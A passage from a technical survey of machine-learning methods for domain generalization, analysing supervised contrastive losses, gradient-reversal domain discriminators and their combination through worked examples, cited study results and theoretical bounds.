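| GPT-2 (positive, same domain) | 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.950 | 0.05 |
| GROVER (positive, other domain) | 0.3 | 20 | 0.002 | 6.05 |
| Human (negative) | 0.6 | 403 | 0.047 | none |

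The anchor is closer to a human article than to a machine article from another generator, the kind of error domain-invariant training should correct. The anchor's loss is 3.05, the mean of the two positive terms, and nearly all of it comes from the GROVER article.

To find the gradient, expand the logarithm. The loss becomes

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\frac{s_{ip}}{\tau}+\log\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(s_{ia}/\tau),$$

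and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ip}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(P_{ip}-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\Big)\ \text{for a positive},\qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{in}}=\frac{P_{in}}{\tau}\ \text{for a negative}.$$

Each positive thus has a target share of $1/|P(i)|$, here 0.5. The GROVER article is 0.50 below its target, so training pulls the anchor towards it. The GPT-2 article is 0.45 above its target, so training pushes the anchor away from it, even though the two have the same label. The push away from the human article has a weight of 0.05. Scaling the vectors to length 1 then multiplies each weight by $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, because only movement at right angles to the anchor changes its direction. The resulting pull towards the GROVER article is 0.47, and the pushes away from the GPT-2 and human articles are 0.20 and 0.04.

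The first term of the rewritten loss depends only on the average similarity of the positives. For a given average, the second term is smallest when all the positives are equally similar to the anchor. In the example, the average is 0.6, and the loss would be 1.10 instead of 3.05 if both positives had that similarity. The loss therefore favours equal similarity across domains without using domain labels.

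The loss also aligns the domains one class at a time so, like a separate discriminator for each class, it does not penalize a feature that detects pneumonia just because pneumonia is more common at one hospital. But it acts only on the source domains. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that examples from an unseen domain may still end up far from source examples of the same class.

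These properties depend on the exact form of the loss. Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging the positives' shares before taking the logarithm. In the worked example, that version would pull the anchor towards the GPT-2 article with a weight of 0.05 and towards the GROVER article with a weight of only 0.0001. One close positive would therefore be enough, and the other domain would hardly matter. This version reached only 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

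*SINCERE* (Feeney and Hughes, 2023) treats the push between examples of the same class as a defect, which worsens as the number of positives grows because the target share shrinks. Its corrected loss leaves the other positives out of the denominator, so each positive is compared only with the negatives. In the worked example, both positives would then attract the anchor, with weights of 0.02 and 0.48 before the adjustment for length. For a given average similarity, the corrected loss is still lowest when all positives are equally similar to the anchor.

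On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they measured how similar each test image was to the nearest training image of its own class and to the nearest of another class. The gap between the median similarities was 0.270 with the original loss and 0.854 with theirs. Accuracy on the same classes did not improve significantly, but the features transferred better to all six other datasets they tried.

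### The self-supervised and triplet losses

The self-supervised contrastive loss has the same formula, but the anchor's only positive is its own altered copy. Every other example is a negative, including those of the same class. If the article with similarity 0.9 in the table were the anchor's altered copy, the loss would be 0.05 and the GROVER article would be a negative. Training would then change almost nothing, and would push the two machine articles very slightly further apart. The *EAGLE* detector uses this version, so any alignment between its generators has to come mainly from the discriminator and the classification loss.

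Wei and colleagues report that adding a self-supervised contrastive loss directly to ordinary training lowers accuracy on unseen domains. They construct a two-dimensional example in which the features minimize this loss on the training domain, but the classifier mislabels every example from a second domain. Their remedies include stronger augmentations and positives from other domains, which connect examples of the same class across domains.

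The triplet loss compares an anchor with one positive and one negative:

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\ \|z_i-z_p\|^2-\|z_i-z_n\|^2+m\big).$$

The triplet loss is zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin $m$. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2s$, so the GPT-2, human and GROVER articles are at 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. With the human article as the negative and a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0 if the program picks the GPT-2 article as the positive and 0.8 if it picks the GROVER article. Users of the triplet loss therefore usually search for hard examples, whereas the supervised contrastive loss gives them more weight automatically.

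Khosla and colleagues derive the triplet loss, with a margin of $2\tau$, from their supervised contrastive loss with one positive and one negative. The derivation is only a rough guide, because one approximation requires the positive to be much closer to the anchor than the negative is, and the other requires them to be about equally close.

### Which examples share a batch

The loss acts only on pairs within a batch. When there are few classes, random batches often contain enough positives from other domains. With two classes, three equally large source domains and 32 examples per batch, an anchor has about ten such positives, not counting altered copies. With the 65 classes of OfficeHome, the average falls to 0.3, and about 73% of anchors have none. For most anchors, the loss is then effectively self-supervised. Using domain labels to draw batches can avoid this. For example, a batch of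 five classes with two images per class from each of three sources gives every anchor four positives from other domains.

Negatives should include examples from the anchor's own domain. If the anchor is a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and all the negatives are healthy images from NIH, the metal token in the corner is enough to tell them apart. A healthy image from Mount Sinai rules out this shortcut, because it has the same kind of token but a different diagnosis.

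Larger batches give the loss more examples to compare with each anchor, but they need a lot of memory. In *Domain Generalization for Text Classification with Memory-Based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Tan, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem by training RoBERTa-large to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of three product types and testing it on a fourth. They did the same for rumour detection in tweets about five news events. Their batches held only 16 texts, so they added a memory bank, which stores features and labels from recent batches so the loss can compare them with the anchor too. All the contrastive versions kept the ordinary classification loss.

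| Training | Reviews, accuracy | Rumours, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.50% | 62.04 |
| DANN | 93.04% | 61.83 |
| Supervised contrastive, no bank | 92.69% | 61.63 |
| With a bank of 64 texts | 93.70% | 65.12 |
| With a bank of 128 texts | 93.85% | 64.86 |
| With a bank of 256 texts | 93.62% | 63.81 |

F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are rumours with the share of rumours that the model flags. The plain loss made little difference on the reviews and did slightly worse than ERM on the rumours, whereas the bank improved both results. Larger banks did not help further, which Tan and colleagues attribute to outdated features. With 16 texts per batch, a bank of 256 holds features from up to 16 training steps earlier. The team chose the bank size and temperature on the split with books as the target, one of the four splits in the average for reviews. The bank of 128 added only 0.6 GB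 to the 14.1 GB of memory that a batch of 16 needed, whereas they estimated that a batch of 128 would need 64.3 GB.

Their experiments with reviews in several languages are an extreme case, with only two texts per batch. By the formula, the plain loss is then always zero, because the only positive is also the whole denominator if the two texts have the same label, and there is no positive if they don't. Accuracy on German reviews was therefore almost the same with the plain loss (93.12%) as without it (93.02%), but it rose to 93.77% with a bank of 128.

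Temperature determines how much the most similar examples dominate. At a temperature of 1, the three shares in the worked example would be 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32. The GPT-2 article would be below its target of 0.5, so training would pull the anchor slightly towards it instead of pushing it away. A low temperature corrects unequal similarities more sharply but makes the loss depend on fewer negatives. Khosla and colleagues used 0.1 and found that much lower values made training numerically unstable. Tan and colleagues chose 0.2.

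### Changing the similarity, the temperature or the anchor

Kutsuna (2023), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts*, measures similarity differently for positives and negatives:

$$\phi_\kappa=\frac{1+s}{1+\kappa(1-s)}-1,$$

with a larger $\kappa$ for positives than for negatives. In one of his settings, similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to positives count as 0.88 and 0.20, while a similarity of 0.6 to a negative counts as 0.67. The anchor must therefore be closer to its positives by a margin before the loss becomes small. Using the same $\kappa$ for both made little difference, which supports the view that the margin is what matters. Like the loss of Feeney and Hughes, Kutsuna's loss leaves the other positives out of the denominator.

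He tested it on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. A model trained with cross-entropy on three of the hospitals reached 99.4% accuracy on new images from those hospitals but only 55.0% and 52.9% on the other two, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding a supervised contrastive loss with ordinary cosine similarity raised these to 72.4% and 56.9%, and the setting described above raised them to 80.2% and 63.4%.

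However, the results for the second hospital varied by several points between runs. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, reached 80.0% and 59.9% without any contrastive loss. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from many locations, neither contrastive loss made much difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting overfitting in general (regularization) rather than from aligning domains specifically.

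Kutsuna also shows how sensitive the loss can be to temperature. On photographs of faces, he measured accuracy in predicting blond hair for the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. With cosine similarity, accuracy was 43.6% at a temperature of 0.1, 65.0% at 1 and 76.8% at 10. The lowest accuracy came at 0.1, the value that worked for Khosla and colleagues. Kutsuna's own loss reached 88.4% at its best setting.

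Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, a workshop paper from 2023 that appeared online in 2026, vary the temperature from one negative to another. Their loss is self-supervised. A domain discriminator estimates the probability $w_{ij}$ that anchor $i$ and negative $j$ come from the same domain, and the temperature for that pair is

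$$\tau_{ij}=\max\Big(\tau_\alpha+\tau_\beta\Big(\frac{1}{K}-w_{ij}\Big),\ \tau_{\min}\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of domains, $\tau_\alpha$ the base temperature, $\tau_\beta$ the strength of the adjustment and $\tau_{\min}$ a lower limit. The weight of a negative in the gradient is proportional to $\exp(s_{ij}/\tau_{ij})/\tau_{ij}$. With two domains, $\tau_\alpha=0.2$ and $\tau_\beta=0.5$, a probability of 0.7 gives a temperature of 0.1 and a probability of 0.3 gives 0.3. If both negatives have a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor, the first counts about 84 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on negatives that seem to share the anchor's domain. Unlike in DANN, the discriminator sends no gradient back to the features.

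Lewis and colleagues tested this on the task of telling 3 from 5 in coloured handwritten digits. The digits were red in one source domain, blue in the other and green in the target, with some random variation in colour. After contrastive training, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features using either 1% of the digit labels (69 images) or all of them. They also trained a probe to tell red from blue.

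| Contrastive training | Probe accuracy (red or blue) | Green digits, 1% of labels | Green digits, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Negatives from the same domain only | 49.6% | 72.8% | 88.6% |
| With DANN | 54.3% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| Temperature set for each pair | 52.0% | 81.9% | 87.1% |
| With random colour changes | 49.0% | 97.8% | 98.5% |

The ranking of the methods depends on how many labels are available. With 1% of the labels, standard training beat both DANN and same-domain negatives, even though its features revealed the most about the domain. With all the labels, standard training came last. Random colour changes beat every other method, but they rely on knowing in advance how the domains differ.

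Colour variation within each domain was essential. When every digit in a domain had exactly the same colour, the four versions of the method that Lewis and colleagues tried scored between 47% and 52% on green digits, no better than guessing. In one version the probe was 50.2% accurate, so the features were close to invariant between red and blue but useless for green digits.

Lewis and colleagues also left out the projection head because it made the results worse. They suggest that the head itself can remove domain information, leaving more of it in the features underneath. Since the head is usually discarded after training, a probe should test the features that the final classifier uses, not the head's output.

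A variant for medical images changes the anchor because laboratories stain blood cells differently. In *Stain-aware Domain Alignment for Imbalance Blood Cell Classification*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue that an anchor with its own laboratory's stain distorts the comparison. Their method separates each image into stain colours and a map of how much stain each point absorbed. It sorts the stain colours into three clusters and recolours each cell with stains from the two clusters other than its own. The anchor is the average of the features of the original and the two recoloured copies, so differences due to stain partly cancel out.

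Each model was trained on three public datasets and tested on a fourth, with each of the four held out in turn. The average F1, with each cell type counting equally, was 63.2 for ERM, 62.2 with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss and 68.2 with averaged anchors. Adding a loss that aligned the images region by region raised the F1 from 68.2 to 68.6. The ablation did not include ERM trained on recoloured images, so it does not show how much recolouring would have helped without a contrastive loss.

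### The DomainNet transfer study

Tan, Tan and Yeo (2023), in *Transferability of Representations Learned Using Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested whether training on several domains with this loss produces features that are more useful on other datasets. They trained two ResNet-50 networks, one with the supervised contrastive loss and one with cross-entropy, on 409,832 pooled images from DomainNet, which contains 345 classes of objects in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. They then froze both networks and trained new linear classifiers on seven other datasets.

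The contrastive features did better on all seven datasets, with an average accuracy of 68.2% against 62.2%. The difference ranged from about 2 points on CIFAR-10 to almost 10 on aircraft models. The comparison was not entirely equal, because the contrastive network used batches of 1,024 images and the other used 512. All images were only 32 pixels wide.

The settings mattered as much as the choice of loss. Changing the temperature from 0.13 to 0.07 lowered the contrastive network's average to 63.2%, and altering the images differently lowered it to 60.7%, below the cross-entropy network's average.

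Khosla and colleagues found no such advantage after training on ImageNet. Over 12 other datasets, their loss averaged 84.3% and cross-entropy 84.7%. They retrained the whole network on each new dataset, whereas the DomainNet study trained only a linear classifier, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. DomainNet's variety of styles is another possible reason, but Tan, Tan and Yeo did not test this by training on a single style. Both studies used labelled data from the new datasets, so neither measures accuracy on a target domain for which no data exist.

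### Where the loss breaks

The loss relies heavily on correct labels. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (2025) describes it as moving each example towards the centre of its class, which helps when the labels are reliable and the examples equally informative. If 10% of the labels in a balanced two-class problem are wrong at random, 18% of the pairs with matching labels join different classes. The gradient makes this worse because it pulls hardest towards the least similar positives. The same pull would act on the GROVER article in the worked example if it were a mislabelled human article.

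Having too few positives from other domains is a harder failure to notice, because the loss can still fall as each domain forms its own clusters. If a class occurs in only one source domain, changing how batches are drawn doesn't help. *Aggregation of Disentanglement* (2023) cites evidence that forcing together overly difficult pairs from different domains can also harm generalization. *SelfReg* (2021) uses only positive pairs, but in the blood-cell comparison by Li and colleagues it scored 62.9, no better than ERM.

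Finally, the loss can erase useful differences within a class. With balanced classes, it is lowest when all examples of a class have the same features. For the text detector, this would remove the differences between generators, as intended, but also anything else that distinguishes one machine-written article from another. A later task might need those details. Feeney and Hughes mention earlier work that adds a loss to spread out features within a class.

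The transfer results of Khosla and colleagues may contain an example of the supervised contrastive loss removing useful information. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, their ResNet-50 scored 58.0% with this loss, 63.2% with cross-entropy and 63.5% with the self-supervised loss. SUN397 accounts for the whole difference between the supervised contrastive and cross-entropy averages. ImageNet's labels mostly name objects, so pulling together all photographs of the same kind of object could remove information about the surroundings, although Khosla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

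## Combining the two losses in one training run

Researchers combine a domain discriminator with a supervised contrastive loss, hoping each will offset the other's weakness. Training against the discriminator matches the overall feature distributions across domains, but it can align one class with a different class in another domain. The contrastive loss separates the classes and pulls together features of the same class from different domains, but it compares only examples within the same batch.

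### The joint objective

The usual objective adds a weighted contrastive loss to the objective of DANN:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w,\,q}\;\max_{g}\;\; L_{\text{class}}(\phi,w)\;+\;\alpha\,L_{\text{con}}(\phi,q)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(\phi,g).$$

Here $q$ is the projection head and $\alpha$ is the weight of the contrastive loss. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives DANN, setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training with a contrastive loss, and setting both to zero gives ERM.

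Lin, Zhu and Meng (2026), in *Cross-subject Muscle Fatigue Detection via Adversarial and Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use this objective to recognise three levels of fatigue from the electrical activity of leg muscles, treating each person as a domain. They weight the contrastive loss by 0.5 and the domain loss by 0.8. The reversal layer also multiplies the gradient it passes to the features by a factor that rises from 0 to 0.2. The domain loss therefore has a weight of 0.8 when training the discriminator, but its reversed gradient reaches the features with a weight of at most 0.16.

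### One training step

For the text detector with five source generators, one step goes as follows.

1. The program draws eight human and eight machine-written articles from each of the five domains and makes two altered copies of each, which gives 160 texts.
2. The feature extractor turns each text into a vector. The vector goes to the classifier, to the projection head, and through the gradient reversal layer to the discriminator.
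3. The program computes the cross-entropy of the class predictions, the contrastive loss over the projected vectors, and the cross-entropy of the domain predictions.
4. One backward pass computes the gradients. The classifier, projection head and discriminator each receive the gradient of their own loss, and the feature extractor receives the combination
$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial\theta_\phi}+\alpha\frac{\partial L_{\text{con}}}{\partial\theta_\phi}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_\phi}.$$
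5. All four parts take a downhill step at once, and the program updates $\lambda$ according to its schedule.

After training, only the feature extractor and the classifier remain in use.

The discriminator should act on the features that the classifier uses. *CRCC* (Wong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that distinguishes patients with depression from healthy people using recordings of brain activity. Its classifier and discriminators take the features directly as input, and only the contrastive loss has a projection head. Putting a discriminator after the projection head would risk the problem that Lewis and colleagues suspected on their coloured digits, where the features revealed more about the domain as the head grew.

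### Scheduling the reversal weight

If the reversed gradient is strong from the start, it can disrupt the features before the contrastive loss has grouped them by class. Menta (2026), in *LASE*, describes this problem in a system for recognising a speaker's voice across English, Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The classes are voices and the domains are languages. A small trainable network on top of a frozen speech network produces the features, and there is no separate classification loss. The weight on the reversed gradient stays at 0 for 200 steps, rises to 0.1 over the next 500 and stays there for the last 300. Menta tried three schedules and found that raising the weight earlier made the contrastive loss collapse, while raising it later slowed the removal of language information.

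Lin and colleagues also report that the losses often oscillate when the reversal weight rises quickly. Their weight is 0.17 halfway through training, compared with 0.99 in the schedule of Ganin and colleagues.

Throughout training, the language loss in Menta's main run stayed near $\ln 4$, the value for guessing among four languages. Menta takes this as evidence that the features carried no usable language information. But the loss was already near $\ln 4$ during the first 200 steps, when no reversed gradient reached the features. Either the contrastive loss had hidden the language by itself or the discriminator was not learning. The published formula suggests the second explanation, because it also multiplies the discriminator's own loss by the reversal weight, which would have stopped the discriminator from learning during those steps. A fresh probe trained on the features would have helped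 to distinguish the two explanations.

### Joint training, frozen features and a blocked gradient

In joint training, the classification loss also shapes the features. It preserves details that help separate the classes, but it encourages the model to use any domain-specific shortcut that lowers the loss on the source data.

Khosla and colleagues trained in two stages, fitting the classifier only after freezing the features. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) still describes supervised contrastive training this way. Freezing prevents the classifier from changing the features, but the classifier can still exploit any domain information left in them, and it cannot recover class information that the first stage discarded.

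A third option is to train the classifier alongside the other parts but block its gradient before it reaches the feature extractor. The features then receive the same gradients as in the first stage of two-stage training. This avoids a separate training run and lets researchers track the classifier's accuracy during training. However, the features change while the classifier trains, so it may need a final round of training once they are fixed.

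When the encoder receives no classification gradient, it gets class information only from the contrastive loss. If that loss is removed, the encoder could perfectly satisfy the remaining adversarial loss by producing identical features for every input. A meaningful test of the discriminator without the contrastive loss therefore needs joint training, or at least a classification loss in the first stage.

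In *Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series*, Gupta, Muthukrishna and Audenaert (2025) first trained networks to classify simulated supernovae and other short-lived events as two telescopes would record them, adding either a supervised contrastive loss or a discriminator. They then froze the features and trained a small network to predict redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. With redshift labels from the first telescope only, the mean squared error on the second was 0.104 for plain classification, 0.073 with the contrastive loss and 0.074 with the discriminator. When the small network also had labels from the second telescope's simulations, plain classification was somewhat more accurate than either alternative. The near-equal scores of the two losses are consistent with their having much the same effect, but Gupta and colleagues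 did not test them together.

### When the losses overlap or conflict

Suppose the contrastive loss reaches its ideal, where all examples of a class share one point in feature space and different classes have different points. The features then reveal the class and nothing else. Their information about the domain is exactly the information that the class carries:

$$I(Z;D)=I(Y;D),$$

where $Y$ is the class.

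If every domain has the same class proportions, $I(Y;D)$ is zero. The best discriminator then gives the same probabilities for every input, so moving the features does not change its loss and the reversed gradient is zero.

If the class proportions differ between domains, the only domain information left to remove is class information. In the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rate is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. With equal numbers of images from the two hospitals, a pneumonia image has a 97% chance of coming from Mount Sinai, and an image without pneumonia has a 60% chance of coming from NIH. The mutual information between class and hospital is 0.11 nats, so the best discriminator's loss is 0.58, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Full invariance would require each class's point to hold the same share of both hospitals' images, which is possible only if many images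 are mapped to the wrong class's point.

The conflict also appears in the gradients. If the discriminator's estimate changes smoothly between the two points, the reversed gradient pushes Mount Sinai's pneumonia images towards the other class and NIH's pneumonia images away from it. This separates the pneumonia images by hospital, while the contrastive loss pulls them back together.

The contrastive loss offers some protection against complete collapse. In this example, perfect features lower the classification loss by 0.47 compared with giving every image the same features. By the collapse criterion for DANN, collapse becomes the better solution when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.47/0.11$, or about 4.1. With a low temperature and large batches, perfect features also lower the contrastive loss by about 0.47, so the threshold rises by a factor of $1+\alpha$, to about 6.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

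Researchers can avoid the conflict by drawing the same class proportions from every domain, as in the training step above, or by using a separate discriminator for each class. Wong and colleagues use separate discriminators. One of their seven sites supplied 148 healthy people and no patients, while another supplied 216 patients and 3 healthy people, so a single discriminator could identify these sites largely from the diagnosis. With separate discriminators, ideal contrastive features would leave no domain information to remove, whatever the class proportions.

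In domain generalization, adding the discriminator can therefore help only when training does not reach the contrastive ideal. This is normal, because batches contain few cross-domain pairs, training ends early, and new examples do not land exactly on the points that the training examples occupy. The discriminator may then remove differences between domains that the contrastive loss leaves in place.

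*Semi-supervised Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Seagrass Detection Using Multispectral Images* combines an adversarial loss with a contrastive alignment loss that uses a few labelled target examples. With one labelled example per class, accuracy at a new coastal site was 72.5% with the contrastive loss alone and 93.3% with both losses. With five per class, it was 91.4% and 93.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The adversarial loss helped most when there were few labelled pairs across the two sites.

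In domain adaptation with unlabelled target data, the supervised contrastive loss cannot use the target examples, so even reaching its minimum on the source data does not determine where the target features lie. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* applies the supervised contrastive loss to labelled synthetic data and a self-supervised contrastive loss to unlabelled real data, and uses gradient reversal with a domain discriminator to align the features of the two domains. The discriminator provides alignment that the supervised loss cannot, though it may still align the wrong classes.

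### The four-cell test

To show that the two losses help each other, a study needs results for four versions of the same system: with neither loss, with the discriminator alone, with the contrastive loss alone, and with both. If $a_0$, $a_D$, $a_C$ and $a_{DC}$ are the four accuracies, the interaction is

$$a_{DC}-a_D-a_C+a_0 .$$

A positive value means that training with both losses improves accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, and "synergy" should refer to this result. The weaker claim that each loss contributes something requires only that $a_{DC}$ exceed both $a_D$ and $a_C$. All four versions need the same data, image or text alterations, and tuning effort, and the test should cover several unseen domains and repeated runs.

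Most studies report only some of these results. The table includes the complete set from Lin and colleagues and two sets from *PiRL* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2022). *PiRL* combines two related losses, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for alignment, which measures the difference between feature distributions without a discriminator, and a triplet loss. In all three sets, each domain is a person.

| Study and task | Neither | Discriminator or MMD only | Contrastive or triplet only | Both |
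|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, muscle fatigue | 62.4% | 81.9% | 87.5% | 95.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, stress | 64.3% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 70.6% |
| Cao and colleagues, sleep apnea | 75.2% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, depression (balanced accuracy) | not reported | 53.0% | 52.9% | 64.5% |

The fatigue study is the closest match to the full recipe. Its discriminator added 19.4 percentage points of accuracy on its own and 7.8 when the contrastive loss was already in use. The interaction is $-11.6$ points, so the gains from the two losses overlapped, although the combination did best. Part of this overlap may be a ceiling effect, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The two contributions were almost independent when measured in odds, because the discriminator multiplied the ratio of correct to incorrect answers by 2.7 without the contrastive loss and by 2.9 with it.

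The evidence is thin, however. Lin and colleagues recorded 12 healthy young volunteers doing calf raises, and the four results come from a single split with three people left out. The full system did better on this split than on the other three, and its average over all four splits was 93.5%. They also describe the left-out people as a validation set and mention no separate test set, so the choice of settings may have favoured the full system. Because every volunteer continued until exhaustion and so passed through all three fatigue levels, a conflict caused by missing classes was unlikely.

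In Cao and colleagues' results, the two losses look much more redundant. MMD added 2.2 and 4.3 points on its own but only 0.5 and 0.8 on top of the triplet loss. They also tried a DANN-style discriminator without the triplet loss, and it did not significantly improve results on either task.

The depression results suggest the opposite. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on patients and on healthy people, so guessing gives 50%. At a site left out of training, using either loss alone gave close to 50%, while using both gave 64.5%. The interaction would be positive unless the missing result were below 41.4%, which is worse than guessing. But a simple network trained without either loss reached 57.0%, more than either single-loss version, so those versions may have trained badly. The standard deviations of the single-loss results were 6 and 8 points. The contrastive loss also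 differs from the standard one because each anchor has a single positive, which comes from another site. Choosing pairs without regard to site lowered the score from 64.5% to 60.4%.

Menta's study compares backbones but does not test the two losses separately. Its ablation is labelled as a test of gradient reversal, but it applies both losses to a different speech network. For the eight synthetic voices used in training, the new system's average similarity between two recordings fell by 0.013 when the language changed, compared with 0.083 for an existing speaker-recognition network. For eight new Indian-accented voices, the drops were 0.026 and 0.006 respectively, so the new system did no better, although the difference is within sampling error. A run with the contrastive loss alone would be especially useful because Menta's formula has the same gradient as the variant that Khosla and colleagues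 rejected, so this loss may do little to pull together recordings in different languages.

The *EAGLE* detector's results with GROVER left out do show a positive interaction, but for a self-supervised contrastive loss.

### MsCtrl

*Letting Go of Self-Domain Awareness*, a 2023 conference paper by Ma, Chen and colleagues, presents MsCtrl, a method closely related to the joint recipe. MsCtrl combines a supervised contrastive loss with adversarial training but has no domain discriminator.

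Its contrastive loss uses domain labels as well as class labels. Each anchor's positives come only from other domains, and negatives from the anchor's own domain are weighted about 1.7 times as heavily as other negatives. For an anchor photograph of a horse, a sketch of a horse is a positive, and a photograph of a dog is a more heavily weighted negative. As in Feeney and Hughes's loss, the denominator excludes other positives.

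The adversarial part uses two classifiers and strongly altered copies of the source images, which stand in for an unseen domain. Training alternates between two updates:

$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{con}}+\alpha' L_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha')L_{\text{dis}},\qquad
\min_{w_1,\,w_2}\; L_{\text{class}}-\beta' L_{\text{dis}}.$$

$L_{\text{dis}}$ is the disagreement between the classifiers on the altered images, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are weights. The classifiers learn to disagree on these images while still classifying the source images correctly. The feature extractor then learns features on which the classifiers agree. The disagreement resembles the divergence in the Ben-David bound.

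On PACS with ResNet-18, Ma and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.4% for MsCtrl, compared with 78.5% for ERM and 78.6% for DANN. An earlier method that uses classifier disagreement without the contrastive loss scored 81.7%. On OfficeHome, MsCtrl scored 66.3%, compared with 62.7% for both ERM and DANN.

Accuracy on PACS varied with the choice of positives: 82.9% with all images of the class, 83.4% with only those from the anchor's own domain, and 86.4% with only those from other domains. Ma and colleagues also found that training reduced the average distance between positives by only 3% when all images of the class counted as positives, but by a factor of nearly 28 when positives came only from other domains. Ordinary supervised pairs can therefore leave the features far from the contrastive ideal.

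Their main ablation varies the altered images and the adversarial training, so it does not test all four combinations of the two losses. Accuracy was 82.9% with adversarial training on unaltered images, 84.8% with altered images but no adversarial training, and 86.4% with both. Both reduced versions appear to keep the contrastive loss, whereas the 78.5% baseline is plain ERM. Adversarial training therefore adds 1.6 points to a system that already has altered images and, it seems, the contrastive loss. They report no result for the same system without the contrastive loss.

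### Zero-shot adaptation by mixing and contrast

*Zero-shot domain adaptation based on dual-level mix and contrast* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024) combines adversarial and contrastive training for a problem between domain adaptation and domain generalization. Suppose one hospital has images of a rare disease and a common one, while another has images of only the common disease. The model must diagnose the rare disease at the second hospital. Ordinary adversarial training can compare the two hospitals' images of the common disease, but the features it learns may not be invariant for the rare one.

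One method creates intermediate examples by taking weighted averages of pairs of images, for instance with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and mixes the class and domain labels in the same proportions. A shared feature extractor feeds a branch that predicts class and a branch that predicts domain, with gradient reversal on the domain branch. The class branch learns to give similar features to mixed images with the same class content but different domains, while the domain branch learns to give similar features to those with the same domain content but different classes. Training alternates between the adversarial and classification losses as one pair and the two contrastive losses as the other.

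Unlike the standard supervised contrastive loss, this one gives each mixed image one positive partner and treats the other mixed images as negatives, even when they contain the same classes.

Yu and Sakuma tested the method on images of digits, letters and clothing that they converted between styles such as greyscale, colour and photographic negative. Average accuracy across five style changes was 75.6% for the full method, 67.7% without mixed images in the adversarial training, and 61.5% without the contrastive losses. The contrastive losses added only 4 points when the style changed from greyscale to edge drawings, but 32 points from greyscale to negatives. Blending works unusually well for negatives because a mix of a greyscale image and its negative is a plausible intermediate style. On OfficeHome, where the styles differ in more complicated ways, an earlier method did better in 7 of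 12 tests. They didn't test the contrastive losses without adversarial training, so the results don't show whether the discriminator was necessary.

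## When invariant features cannot transfer

Adversarial training can reach a low source error and perfectly matched features while leaving the classifier wrong on every target example, as happened with the text detector with crossed classes. Several theoretical results give conditions under which invariance can cause such harm, and conditions under which it necessarily does.

### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

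*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number $x$. Source inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and $0$, and target inputs between $1$ and $2$. In the source, the class is 1 when $x>-\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. In the target, it is 1 when $x<\tfrac32$ and 0 otherwise. A rule that predicts class 1 only when $x$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ classifies both domains perfectly.

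Now suppose the feature extractor shifts the two domains on top of each other:

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x<0,\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0.\end{cases}$$

Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even a perfect discriminator can only guess. But a feature above $\tfrac12$ now means class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. At 0.8, for instance, the source input $-0.2$, which has class 1, meets the target input 1.8, which has class 0. Whatever the classifier predicts there is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true at every other point, so for every classifier $h$ on these features

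$$\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T(h)=1 .$$

A source error of 5% means a target error of 95%, and further training on the source raises the target error. In the Ben-David bound, the shift raises the best joint error $\beta$ from 0 to 1.

Reflecting the target instead, with $\phi(x)=2-x$ for $x>0$, would have avoided the problem. The target features are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but class 1 lies above $\tfrac12$ in both domains, so a single threshold makes no errors. Both maps give the same source features, classification loss and discriminator loss, so the objective does not favour the reflection over the shift. Which one a real network learns depends on its architecture and starting point.

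### An upper bound with a term for conditional shift

Zhao and colleagues replace $\beta$ with a quantity that is easier to interpret. Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the probability of class 1 given the input in each domain. Their bound is

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)\;+\;\tilde d(S,T)\;+\;\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\;\mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

The divergence $\tilde d$ is closely related to the one in the Ben-David bound. The last term measures conditional shift as the average gap between the two domains' labelling rules.

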